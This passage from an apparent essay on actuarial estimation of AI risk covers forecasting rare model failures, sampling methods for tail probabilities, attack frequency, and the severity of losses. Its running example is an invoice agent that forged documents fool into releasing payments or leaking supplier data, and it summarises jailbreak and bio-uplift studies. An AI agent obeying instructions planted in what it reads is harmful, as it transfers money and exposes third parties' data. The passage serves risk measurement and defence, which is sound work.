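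The same reasoning applies to ordinary users, who aren't trying to make the model misbehave. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 100,000 on average, then 10 million conversations will produce about 100 incidents. Williams and colleagues estimate such averages by replaying past conversations, which requires no assumption about persistence.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see these private conversations, and has looked into whether public ones could replace them. Replaying conversations is also less informative for rarer behaviours. A sample of 100,000 conversations will probably contain no example of something that happens once in a million, but a service with a billion conversations would produce about 1,000.

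### Forecasting failures that the test didn't contain

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduced a way to forecast rare failures before anyone has seen them. Because a model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, the paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced only harmless responses in a test can still have an elicitation probability of 1% or 0.001%, and a count of zero failures does not reveal this probability.

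The aim is to predict how high the elicitation probability will be for the riskiest queries in a much larger deployment. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many observations, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then near the top

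log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This is a straight line, and a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve, which gives −(log n + b)/a. They then convert that score back into a probability.

In a hypothetical test of the invoice agent on 1,000 documents, the fitted line puts the elicitation probability p at 0.1% for the riskiest document in 100 and at 1% for the riskiest in 1,000. This tenfold increase in documents reduces −log p by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight in the score, each further tenfold increase also reduces it by a third. The riskiest document in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

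From the same line, Jones and colleagues calculate three measures of risk:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. It matters most if a criminal can find the best document and send it repeatedly.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. It shows how common reliable attacks are.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response when each of n queries is sent once. If the n elicitation probabilities are p1, p2 and so on, it equals 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn).

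The aggregate risk most closely matches the case of many users who each ask once. But an insurer can't use it directly as a frequency, because in a large deployment it approaches 100% whether there are five failures or 5,000. An analyst could use the same fitted distribution to estimate the expected number of failures, which is the sum of the elicitation probabilities.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

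Jones and colleagues generated queries seeking information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling many responses and judging each one. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

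The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. An alternative method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases. The straight-line method did so in 34%, so its errors were more often overestimates, which are preferable for a safety decision.

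The average error, though, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line depends on only ten scores, so an unusual test sample can easily tilt it.

The attackers in Jones and colleagues' study were also non-adaptive, and the test queries came from the same source as the deployment queries. The study therefore shows that rare failures can be predictable when only the number of queries changes, but not that the forecasts would stay accurate if attackers changed their behavior.

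Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

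Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes a line fitted to ten points too steep and the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The true pattern may also be a curve, in which case the forecast can err in either direction.

The most worrying cause is a rare kind of input that the test does not include. If one invoice in 10,000 has a layout that makes the agent easy to mislead, a test on 1,000 invoices has a 90% chance of including none. But the agent will read about 200 of them among the 2 million documents it processes in a year. A line fitted to the scores of ordinary invoices cannot predict how the agent will handle the unusual ones.

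Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. The method requires retraining the model, which an insurer usually can't do.

### Measuring very small probabilities

Forecasts like these need an elicitation probability for each test query, and measuring one by sampling alone takes many samples. If a harmful response occurs once in 10,000 samples, 500 samples have a 95% chance of containing none.

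Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful responses much more often, and take their samples from the copy. They then give each harmful response, x, a weight that corrects for the alteration:

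weight = (probability of x under the original model) / (probability of x under the altered copy)

Dividing the sum of the harmful responses' weights by the total number of samples gives an estimate of the original model's elicitation probability. If 250 of 500 responses from the copy are harmful and their average weight is 0.0002, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.0002, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

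They also showed how much testers can miss by checking only one response. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and compared each model's most predictable response with 10,000 sampled ones.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one response | Requests with at least one harmful answer: 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
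| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models look almost equally safe in the first column, but after 10,000 responses, one of them had given harmful answers to about four times as many requests as another. The models are small and an automated judge scored the responses, so the figures don't apply to the strongest current systems.

Rewording a request can matter as much as repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the riskiest of the 25 versions.

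That example compares the original with the worst of many rewrites, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical change. It still shows a problem with testing each goal with only one wording. If the invoice agent's red team had sent the same document 20 times for each goal, its ASR@20 would have applied only to those 50 documents, not to the different ones fraudsters would write for the same goals.

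Angell and colleagues suggest measuring the response to many versions of a request and forecasting from the resulting distribution. When they used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, the forecasts were close. However, they split the rewrites at random, so both groups would generally have contained versions of the same request, and predicting the response to a new request is harder.

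The technique requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of most leading models don't release. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering, which is very different from testing an agent that reads a document, checks a ledger and then pays a bill.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare events in stages, using only prompts and responses. If 10% of prompts produce a response above some level of severity, and 10% of those prompts produce one above a higher level, the chance of exceeding the higher level is 1%. Repeating this step gives estimates for much rarer events without sampling them directly. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6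 would produce extremely long responses.

They generated the prompts artificially, and changing the method substantially changed the estimated probabilities. They therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a standard error of only about 1% of the estimate for models that fail on 0.1% to 0.01% of inputs, but its figures are likewise specific to its chosen distribution of test questions.

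The best estimator also depends on how the analyst will use the result. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, using very small models. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method with less bias usually performed better. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, a method that tended to overestimate could do better. An insurer checking whether it could survive a bad year might reasonably prefer the second method, but it would charge too much if it used the same estimate to calculate its expected annual loss.

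## Estimating how often attacks will come

A red team chooses how many attacks to attempt, so estimates of how often real attacks will come must be based on other evidence.

Suppose the company expects 20 campaigns a year, in each of which a fraudster sends up to 20 documents in pursuit of one payment. The red team's results put the chance that such a campaign succeeds at 29%. After the agent releases a payment, the company phones the supplier to confirm it and the bank screens it for fraud. Suppose 20% of the fraudulent payments get past both checks. The expected number of loss events is then

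20 × 0.29 × 0.20 = 1.16 a year

The 20 campaigns and the 20% are invented, like the rest of the example. The table shows how the results change if there are a tenth as many campaigns or ten times as many. Its last column assumes that campaigns arrive independently and at a steady average rate.

| Campaigns a year | Campaigns that fool the agent | Loss events | Chance of a year without a loss event |
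|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.116 | 89% |
| 20 | 5.8 | 1.16 | 31% |
| 200 | 58 | 11.6 | About 1 in 100,000 |

More red teaming would do little to narrow this range. Even if every campaign fooled the agent, 20 campaigns would cause 4 loss events a year, about 3.4 times the estimate, but the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 100.

The 20% also needs its own evidence. If the phone call misses 40% of fraudulent payments and the bank misses 50%, both miss 20% only if their misses are independent. Srivastava recommends using bounds that hold whatever the dependence. If two controls miss shares a and b, the share that both miss lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and the smaller of a and b. Here the range is 0% to 40%, or up to 2.32 loss events a year. A fraudster who has taken over a real supplier's email and phone line could well defeat both checks, which would push the share towards the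 upper bound.

### Past claims and present exposure

Insurers can estimate claim frequency from a policyholder's own claims history, a method called experience rating. Where that history is too thin, they use exposure rating, which multiplies the amount of exposure by a rate for risks of the same kind. Experience rating also needs a measure of exposure because, as Huang and colleagues point out, identical claim counts can imply different levels of risk. For example, two thefts among 200,000 documents imply ten times the rate of two thefts among 2 million.

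Huang and colleagues consider claims history weak evidence for risks that are rare or changing, and the risks from AI agents are both. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, and that new uses and vulnerabilities are appearing about as fast, so they expect tables of past losses to lag behind.

Credibility weighting blends the two kinds of estimate as claims accumulate:

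estimate = Z × (own experience) + (1 − Z) × (exposure-based estimate), where Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of years of experience, and k is the number of years needed for that experience to get half the weight. For loss events that arrive at a steady rate, k is the average rate among similar companies divided by the variance of their true rates. If those rates average 1.16 losses a year with a standard deviation of 0.54, k is about 4. One year without a loss then gets a weight of 20% and lowers the estimate from 1.16 to 0.93, and four such years lower it to 0.58. Three losses in the first year would instead raise the estimate from 1.16 to 1.53.

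When companies differ more, their average is a worse guide to any one of them, so a company's own record should count sooner. With a standard deviation of 1.16, k falls to 0.86 and a single year of that record gets a weight of 54%.

A single year of data can greatly change an exposure-based estimate that is little more than a guess. Suppose an analyst considers 2, 20 and 200 campaigns a year equally likely, and so expects an average of 4.3 loss events a year. After one year without a loss, the probabilities become 74% for 2 campaigns, 26% for 20 and close to 0% for 200, and the expected number of loss events falls to 0.39 a year.

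That reasoning assumes the company would have noticed a loss. It may not discover a stolen payment until months later, when the real supplier asks for its money. The company's past experience also has to apply to the agent now in use, so years before a change of model or permissions deserve less weight.

### Choosing a unit of exposure

With a good unit of exposure, expected loss is proportional to the number of units, so doubling the units and changing nothing else doubles the expected loss. None of the commonly used units always meets this condition.

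| Unit | Expected loss rises in proportion if... | It doesn't if... |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (here, documents read) | more documents mean more suppliers, some of them dishonest | existing suppliers split the same orders into more invoices |
| Sessions | each session is one user pursuing one goal | some sessions last a minute and others a day |
| Agent actions | each action can cost money, such as releasing a payment | most actions only read or search |
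| Revenue | the company's use of agents grows with its sales | an agent takes over work from clerks while sales stay flat |
| Value within the agent's permissions | thieves take a constant share of what they can reach | thieves ask for ordinary amounts, however high the limit |

Trout and colleagues would like insurers to measure usage directly, in calls to the model or in tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), much as insurers of commercial vehicles collect driving data. They report anecdotal evidence that usage changes abruptly when a company moves from a pilot to full production, a change that its revenue wouldn't reflect. They also note in their appendix that models that reason before answering can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a small gain in performance. A change of model could therefore multiply a token-based premium even if there were nothing more for thieves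 to steal.

For the invoice agent, it makes sense to measure frequency by count and severity by value. Twenty campaigns among 2 million documents is one campaign per 100,000 documents. If the company buys a competitor and the agent starts reading 4 million documents, 40 campaigns is a reasonable estimate, because the new documents come with new suppliers and a second set of fraudsters who know the business. If the existing suppliers switch from monthly to weekly invoices, the number of documents roughly quadruples, but the number of fraudsters probably doesn't. It may therefore be better to estimate attacks per supplier and the agent's own mistakes per document.

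Whatever the unit, exposure is still several steps away from loss. Srivastava's R-BED method distinguishes five quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Total business exposure is everything the activity puts at risk, which here means all supplier payments, including any that clerks still handle.
- AI-influenced exposure is the part in which the system's output affects a decision, in this case the payments based on the agent's 2 million documents.
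- Affected decisions are those touched by a failure, whether or not harm follows. The invoice agent has 5.8 a year from attacks.
- Harmed decisions are the ones that end in harm, which is 1.16 a year.
- Incremental loss is the loss with the AI system minus the loss without it.

A rate is hard to interpret without a clear denominator. The 1.16 harmed decisions are 20% of the affected decisions but only about 0.00006% of the documents. Estimating the loss the agent adds also requires an estimate of how many thefts would occur without it. If clerks doing the same work would let through 0.5 thefts a year, the agent adds 0.66, but if they would let through two, it prevents 0.84. The company needs this difference to decide whether to deploy the agent, while an insurer that covers all payment fraud needs the full 1.16.

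### Pricing each run of an agent

Counting documents treats them all as equally risky. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose trace-economic underwriting, which prices each run of an agent according to what the agent did, using its trace, the log of its messages and tool calls. The insured unit is an episode, consisting of one customer, one task and one trace, because the same command can be harmless on a test system and ruinous at a bank. They would insure only agents with a fixed type of task and limited permissions. Without those limits, traces would vary too much for an insurer to collect enough comparable ones.

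Fixed rules score each action for how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when it occurs and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. Irreversibility multiplies everything else, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The risk score of the whole trace, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average among the highest-scoring fifth of actions. A standard S-shaped curve converts R into a probability of a claim:

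p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R))

The expected claimable loss is then

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here v discounts the loss if the logs would not clearly show its cause, and ρ is the share the customer agrees to bear. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the policy limit. For example, with a deductible of $2,000 and a limit of $50,000, a loss of $30,000 counts as $28,000, and a loss of $1 million counts as $50,000.

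In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates, then runs a conversion on a live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions score zero, but the conversion scores 0.621 and raises the probability of failure to 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss before contract terms is $6,453. This calculation uses only the worst action, while the formula uses the worst fifth, which here is two actions. Averaging those two would lower the probability to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800, so a small change in the scoring rule can change the price substantially.

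Xu and colleagues first tested the method on five batches of 5,000 synthetic episodes. A flat price for all users of a product differed from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode, while trace-based prices differed by $569. Under the flat price, customers with little exposure overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and customers with financial deployments underpaid by up to $55,000.

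The improvement depends heavily on how Xu and colleagues built the simulation. They generated each trace from the episode's true probability of failure plus some noise, which guaranteed that traces would be good predictors of failure. They also chose the claim sizes, which averaged $501,000 for financial tasks and $4,100 for document tasks. With a gap that large, charging by task type alone would remove much of the flat price's error. The simulation shows that trace-based pricing can work when traces contain the right information, but it doesn't show that real traces contain it.

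They then used 1,000 real coding-agent runs recorded in the SWE-smith collection to calculate what would happen if an insurer sent a run to review or to an isolated test environment whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost. The average of the worst 5% of losses fell by 72%, to $3,069, and the insurer intervened in 18.8% of runs. Under a simpler rule, which intervened whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool, that average was $5,018 and the insurer intervened in 25.7% of runs.

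The traces record real agent behaviour, but the losses are hypothetical. Xu and colleagues assigned the dollar amounts and assumed that each intervention would remove a preset share of the loss. They didn't test this by interrupting agents. The comparison between the two rules is more informative than the 72% figure because both rules rely on the same assumptions.

An audit of 300 of the real traces provides some support for the labels. A second expert checked labels that were already filled in and accepted 295 unchanged, although seeing them may have made the expert more likely to agree. The expert gave the reasoning behind the loss figure a full "yes" in only 53.7% of cases and a "partial" in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not confirm the size of the losses.

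The strongest evidence that doesn't depend on invented dollar amounts is more modest and comes from 5,000 real coding runs. When a failed run was compared with a successful one, the failed run had the higher risk score about 64% of the time, against 50% by chance. A neural network trained on the sequences of tool calls reached about 68%. Both results also concern failed coding tasks, which are not the same as insured losses.

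For the invoice agent, the main limitation is that p does not include how many people will attack. The paper's proposed contract excludes losses from prompt injection (instructions planted in what the agent reads) unless the customer followed specified controls and the contract covers the remaining risk. The method could help price the agent's own mistakes, but the company still needs another source for its estimate of 20 campaigns.

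### Evidence on real attack rates

AI developers publish some counts of misuse, such as the accounts they ban and the content they remove. Trout and colleagues collected these figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and warn that a developer that invests more in detection will find more misuse. A policy change can affect the counts even more. In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that let people make shared chats discoverable and removed the links in bulk. Those removals made up over 80% of the moderation measures it took on its own initiative that year, and Trout and colleagues left them out.

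The developers' counts also mix harm that occurred with harm that the developers prevented. More importantly for the invoice agent, account bans apply to people who use the developer's service. A fraudster who emails a forged invoice to a company doesn't need an account with the company's AI provider, so they may never appear in the provider's reports.

Trout and colleagues also combined these disclosures with lawsuits and a public database of AI incidents, and compared the result with an index of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the whole period. This rate still fell when they dropped any one data source, but it rose when they dropped both the incident database and the lawsuits. They attribute the rise partly to missing data for 2023.

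Scaling a 2023 incident rate with usage would have overestimated 2025 incidents about fivefold. Either AI became safer per unit of usage, or usage grew fastest in low-risk applications, or reporting didn't keep up. The index can't distinguish these explanations. The incident database depends on media coverage and voluntary submissions, and journalists may lose interest in failures as they become routine. Companies have reason not to disclose their own failures, and lawsuits depend on what lawyers think they can win as well as on what went wrong. The index also has only three yearly points and doesn't separate attacks from accidents. It measures growth from a base year, so it gives no absolute rate to multiply by 2 million documents.

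Software security has much better records. In *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Some of the 495 may have been published earlier, so 1.4% isn't quite the chance that a given vulnerability will be exploited. In a separate count, VulnCheck (2026) found that about 1% of the vulnerabilities published in 2025 had been exploited by the end of that year, though attackers may exploit others later.

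Both figures miss exploitation that nobody detected, and both depend on how many vulnerabilities people publish. If researchers report more minor flaws, the percentage falls without anyone being safer. The choice of denominator matters even more for flaws found with AI. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with AI. Only 126 had become published vulnerabilities, and one of those was confirmed to have been exploited. That is 0.8% of the published vulnerabilities but about 0.004% of the findings.

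The software figures are a good reason not to treat every red team finding as a future attack. But an analyst shouldn't multiply the invoice agent's findings by 1.4%, because the red team chose goals that release money, while many software flaws offer criminals little. The percentage also counts a vulnerability once whether criminals used it against one company or ten thousand, so it doesn't show how many attacks a company should expect.

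The company's own records may be more useful, because fraudsters sent forged invoices to human clerks long before agents read them. Suppose that clerks flagged 12 campaigns in the year before launch, and a separate audit of that year's invoices found 10, including 6 of the clerks' 12. The audit caught half of the campaigns that the clerks flagged. If it also caught half of all campaigns, there were 20. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

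This estimate will be too low if the clerks and the auditors tend to catch the same crude forgeries and miss the same good ones. Even so, counting campaigns provides evidence faster than counting losses, because random variation from year to year is about 22% of the average for a count that averages 20, but about 93% for one that averages 1.16. The company should keep counting after launch, since fraudsters may come more often if they learn that the agent is easier to fool than the clerks were.

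## Estimating the loss from a successful attack

To convert the invoice agent's 1.16 loss events a year into an annual loss, an analyst needs the average cost of each event. This is fairly simple to estimate for a wrong payment, because the harm is mostly the missing money. But when a chatbot gives someone dangerous information, any harm depends on what that person does next.

| Step | Agent pays a forged invoice | Chatbot gives dangerous information |
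|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the output | The payment is what the thief wanted | The answer may be wrong, incomplete or already public |
| Attacker's further work | Moving the money before a bank freezes it | Getting materials and skills, then carrying out the plan |
| Detection | The real supplier asks for its money | Somebody may notice the preparations |
| Damage | The payment and the cost of an investigation | Anything from nothing to many deaths |
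| Recovery | The bank may return some of the money | Often impossible |

### From a wrong payment to a net loss

Srivastava divides containing a failure into three steps: somebody detects it, they act in time, and the action works. The probability of each step is conditional on the step before, so a company that detects every theft but always acts too late contains none of them.

Suppose that a successful forged invoice takes $50,000 on average. The company discovers 80% of the thefts and reports half of those in time, and the bank then recovers half of the money. Investigations add an average of $5,000 per theft. The average loss is

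$50,000 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) + $5,000 = $45,000

and the expected annual loss is 1.16 × $45,000, or about $52,000. This assumes that large thefts are no easier to discover or reverse than small ones. If staff notice large thefts sooner, the true figure is lower.

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's recovery team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in 2025 and got banks to freeze 58% of the money. That rate is easy to misread because the team handles only some of the thefts that victims report. The closest match to the invoice agent's problem is business email compromise, in which criminals use a hacked or imitated email account to get someone to send money. Even if all the frozen money had come from that crime, it would equal only 22% of the losses its victims reported.

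Recovery can also depend on luck. An Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account in April 2025, and its bank could recall the transfer because the FBI had already had the account frozen over another theft a month earlier.

### What the attacker could have done anyway

The company estimates the loss that the invoice agent adds by comparing the agent with clerks. For a chatbot, the comparison is with what the same person could have done using a search engine, a textbook or another model. If 1,000 people a year ask a chatbot for help with a crime, and 60 succeed, compared with 50 who would have succeeded without it, the chatbot has added 10 crimes, although a count of its harmful answers could be as high as 1,000.

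The choice of baseline can hide harm. If two chatbots would give a criminal the same answer, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, although withdrawing both might prevent the crime. A regulator may therefore prefer to compare a world with such models to one without them.

The analyst has to know whether a jailbroken model's answer is any good before estimating how much it helps an attacker. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. Accuracy on mathematics fell by up to 92%. This loss of quality has since become a poor safeguard. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that the loss shrank as the models became more capable. It was minimal for nearly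 all the attacks on Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting, though it tended to persist on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. The paper used harmless biology questions in place of dangerous ones. It recommends that risk assessments assume no loss of usefulness unless someone has tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task.

Even a correct answer may not help much in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that modelled the production of a virus. One group could use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

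The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase by a factor of 2.6. The AI group also got further on most of the intermediate steps, which could matter to someone with more than eight weeks.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when the work was done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. An analyst who used that factor to estimate harm would be assuming that laboratory work improves as much as accuracy does, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gives little support for that. But both studies used models from 2025, which much more capable ones have since replaced.

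Counting harmful outputs also misses harm that involves no forbidden output. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 publicly reported incidents. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, but a model's weakness against adversarial prompts contributed to only 19. Most of the reported abuse apparently didn't require anyone to trick a model, so a red team that looked only for ways around a model's refusals would have missed it. The difference may be exaggerated, because a successful jailbreak is harder for a journalist to see than a fake video. Srivastava keeps a separate category for harm from a system that works exactly as intended.

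### Where severity figures come from

Two estimates of the average loss from a data breach differ by a factor of 45, even though they supposedly describe the same kind of event. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost at $4.99 million. The FBI received 3,963 complaints about data breaches in 2025, with reported losses of $435 million, or about $110,000 per complaint.

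The figures differ partly because the sources cover different groups. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), IBM's survey draws on interviews about 602 breached organisations. The FBI's figures cover anyone who files a complaint, including people who report no loss. The two sources may also count different costs. For ransomware, the FBI says its totals normally leave out lost business, staff time, equipment and outside repair work, and some victims give no figure. The resulting average is about $9,000 per complaint, which is far too low to use as the cost of an attack.

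IBM also reports that "AI-enabled" breaches cost $6 million on average. These are breaches in which the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfakes and malware, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of an attack on a company's own agent. The extra $1 million may not be an effect of AI either, because attackers with better tools may choose richer targets.

Court awards are exact sums, but they measure what a defendant legally owes. An award may include a penalty or exclude losses that the law doesn't recognise. Many claims end in private settlements, and victims who never find out which system harmed them are unlikely to sue.

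AI incident databases cover more kinds of harm but rarely give amounts. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed 1,498 of its incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 were rated 1 and 10 were rated 5. They point out that the ratings are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unspecified amount.

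Averaging such ratings can therefore badly mislead an insurer. Suppose a rating of 1 means a loss of $1,000 and each further level means a loss ten times larger. Two incidents rated 3 have an average loss of $100,000. One incident rated 1 and another rated 5 have the same average rating, but an average loss of about $5 million. The analyst can still count how many incidents reached a given level, because that requires only the order of the levels.

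Li and colleagues describe two other weaknesses of incident data. The databases they used record single events and so omit harm that builds up gradually. When a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, the researchers coded the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision had been wrong. Coding the worst case is reasonable for mapping possible harms, but it would inflate an estimate of actual losses.

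*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents. The number of reports per incident roughly followed a power law with an exponent of about 2.53, meaning that a few incidents received far more reports than the rest. This exponent is unsuitable for estimating losses because it describes press coverage. A celebrity deepfake can attract a hundred articles and cost little, and a company may keep a large theft out of the news.

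### Borrowing a loss distribution

Since AI loss data are scarce, an analyst may have to borrow a distribution from a similar hazard. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls this a lookalike distribution and suggests two ways to adapt it. The first adds a small chance of an extreme failure:

F_AI(x) = (1 − ε) × F(x) + ε × G(x)

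Here F(x) is the probability, under the borrowed distribution, that a loss is no larger than x. G(x) is the same probability under a distribution with much larger losses, and ε is the probability that a loss comes from G. The second way is to start with the borrowed distribution unchanged, refit it as data on AI losses arrive, and test whether its shape still matches the data.

For the invoice agent, the lookalike could be thefts that used forged invoices to deceive clerks. Suppose those cost $45,000 on average, but there is a 2% chance that one deception makes the agent redirect a whole series of payments, at an average cost of $1 million. The average loss rises to

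0.98 × $45,000 + 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $64,100

The 2% of losses assumed to be extreme add 42% to the estimate, and nothing in the clerks' records supports the 2%. Refitting would also be slow to correct it, because at 1.16 losses a year there is an 89% chance of no extreme loss in five years, and the ordinary distribution would then probably appear to fit well.

Perrier's example, an imaginary warehouse business, also depends on its assumptions. In one version of the model, having AI take over all three stages of the work improved the average outcome but worsened the average for the worst 5% of cases. In a second version, which linked the stages differently, it worsened both. Perrier also meant to give the AI forecaster occasional extreme errors, but the chosen values make most of these smaller than its ordinary errors. Anyone who adds an extreme component should check its size in dollars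 as well as its shape.

Borrowing loss data from another kind of attack is justified when the same things determine the size of the loss in both cases. The attackers should want the same thing and face similar limits on how much they can take. Victims should discover and reverse losses about equally fast, and the records should include the same costs. Attackers who steal from clerks want the same thing as those who target the agent, but the limits on how much they can take differ if the agent can release 50 payments before anyone checks them.

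National fraud figures are a weaker match. The FBI's average loss for business email compromise was about $137,000 in 2023, $129,000 in 2024 and $123,000 in 2025. The average is steady, but it includes home buyers who lost their purchase money, and it is a poor guide to losses at a company whose AI agent has a payment limit.

The company can partly check whether the borrowed distribution fits without waiting for losses. It expects 20 campaigns a year, and each forged invoice it identifies states an amount. If these amounts resemble those that fraudsters used to request from clerks, the distribution becomes more credible. For a chatbot that might help someone cause mass casualties, there may be no comparable record, so analysts have to rely more on expert estimates.

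### Whose loss it is

One attack can cause very different losses for the deployer, its insurer and society. Suppose an attacker gets the invoice agent to send out a file of suppliers' bank details. The company spends $200,000 investigating the leak and notifying the suppliers. Its policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit, so the insurer pays $100,000 and the company pays the other $100,000. Criminals then use the details to steal $1.5 million from the suppliers' other customers, who never learn where the details leaked from.

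The insured loss is $100,000, the deployer's loss is $200,000 before insurance, and the victims together lose $1.7 million. An insurer could price this policy correctly without knowing how much harm the agent does. If a court later made the company compensate the other customers, the deployer's loss would rise by up to $1.5 million, but the total would not change. Srivastava therefore records insurance as a transfer of risk and gives it no credit for reducing harm.

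This gap may be common. In most of the incidents Li and colleagues studied, the harm fell on people or organisations that hadn't used the AI system. An estimate based on the deployer's accounts would leave out much of that harm, and the deployer has little financial reason to look for it.

### Reporting harm without a price

Some harms have no agreed price, such as a loss of privacy or dignity. Srivastava proposes reporting the probability that such a harm reaches a stated level:

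P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × P(level k or worse, given harm)

Attackers fool the invoice agent about 5.8 times a year. If 1% of those deceptions reveal the home addresses of self-employed suppliers, and 10% of those leaks affect more than 1,000 people, the expected number of leaks that large is 5.8 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.0058 a year, or about a 0.6% chance of one each year. The company can report this probability next to its financial estimate, along with who would be affected, for how long, and whether the harm is reversible. If the harm has a natural unit, such as hours without a service, the company can also report the expected amount in that unit.

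Keeping the harms separate prevents a large saving on labour from cancelling out a leak of home addresses in a single total, but a company still has to weigh protection against money. If it rejects a $200,000 safeguard against that 0.6% chance, it has decided that the protection isn't worth the money. A regulator or supplier who sees the probability can challenge that decision.

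## Large losses and losses with no known ceiling

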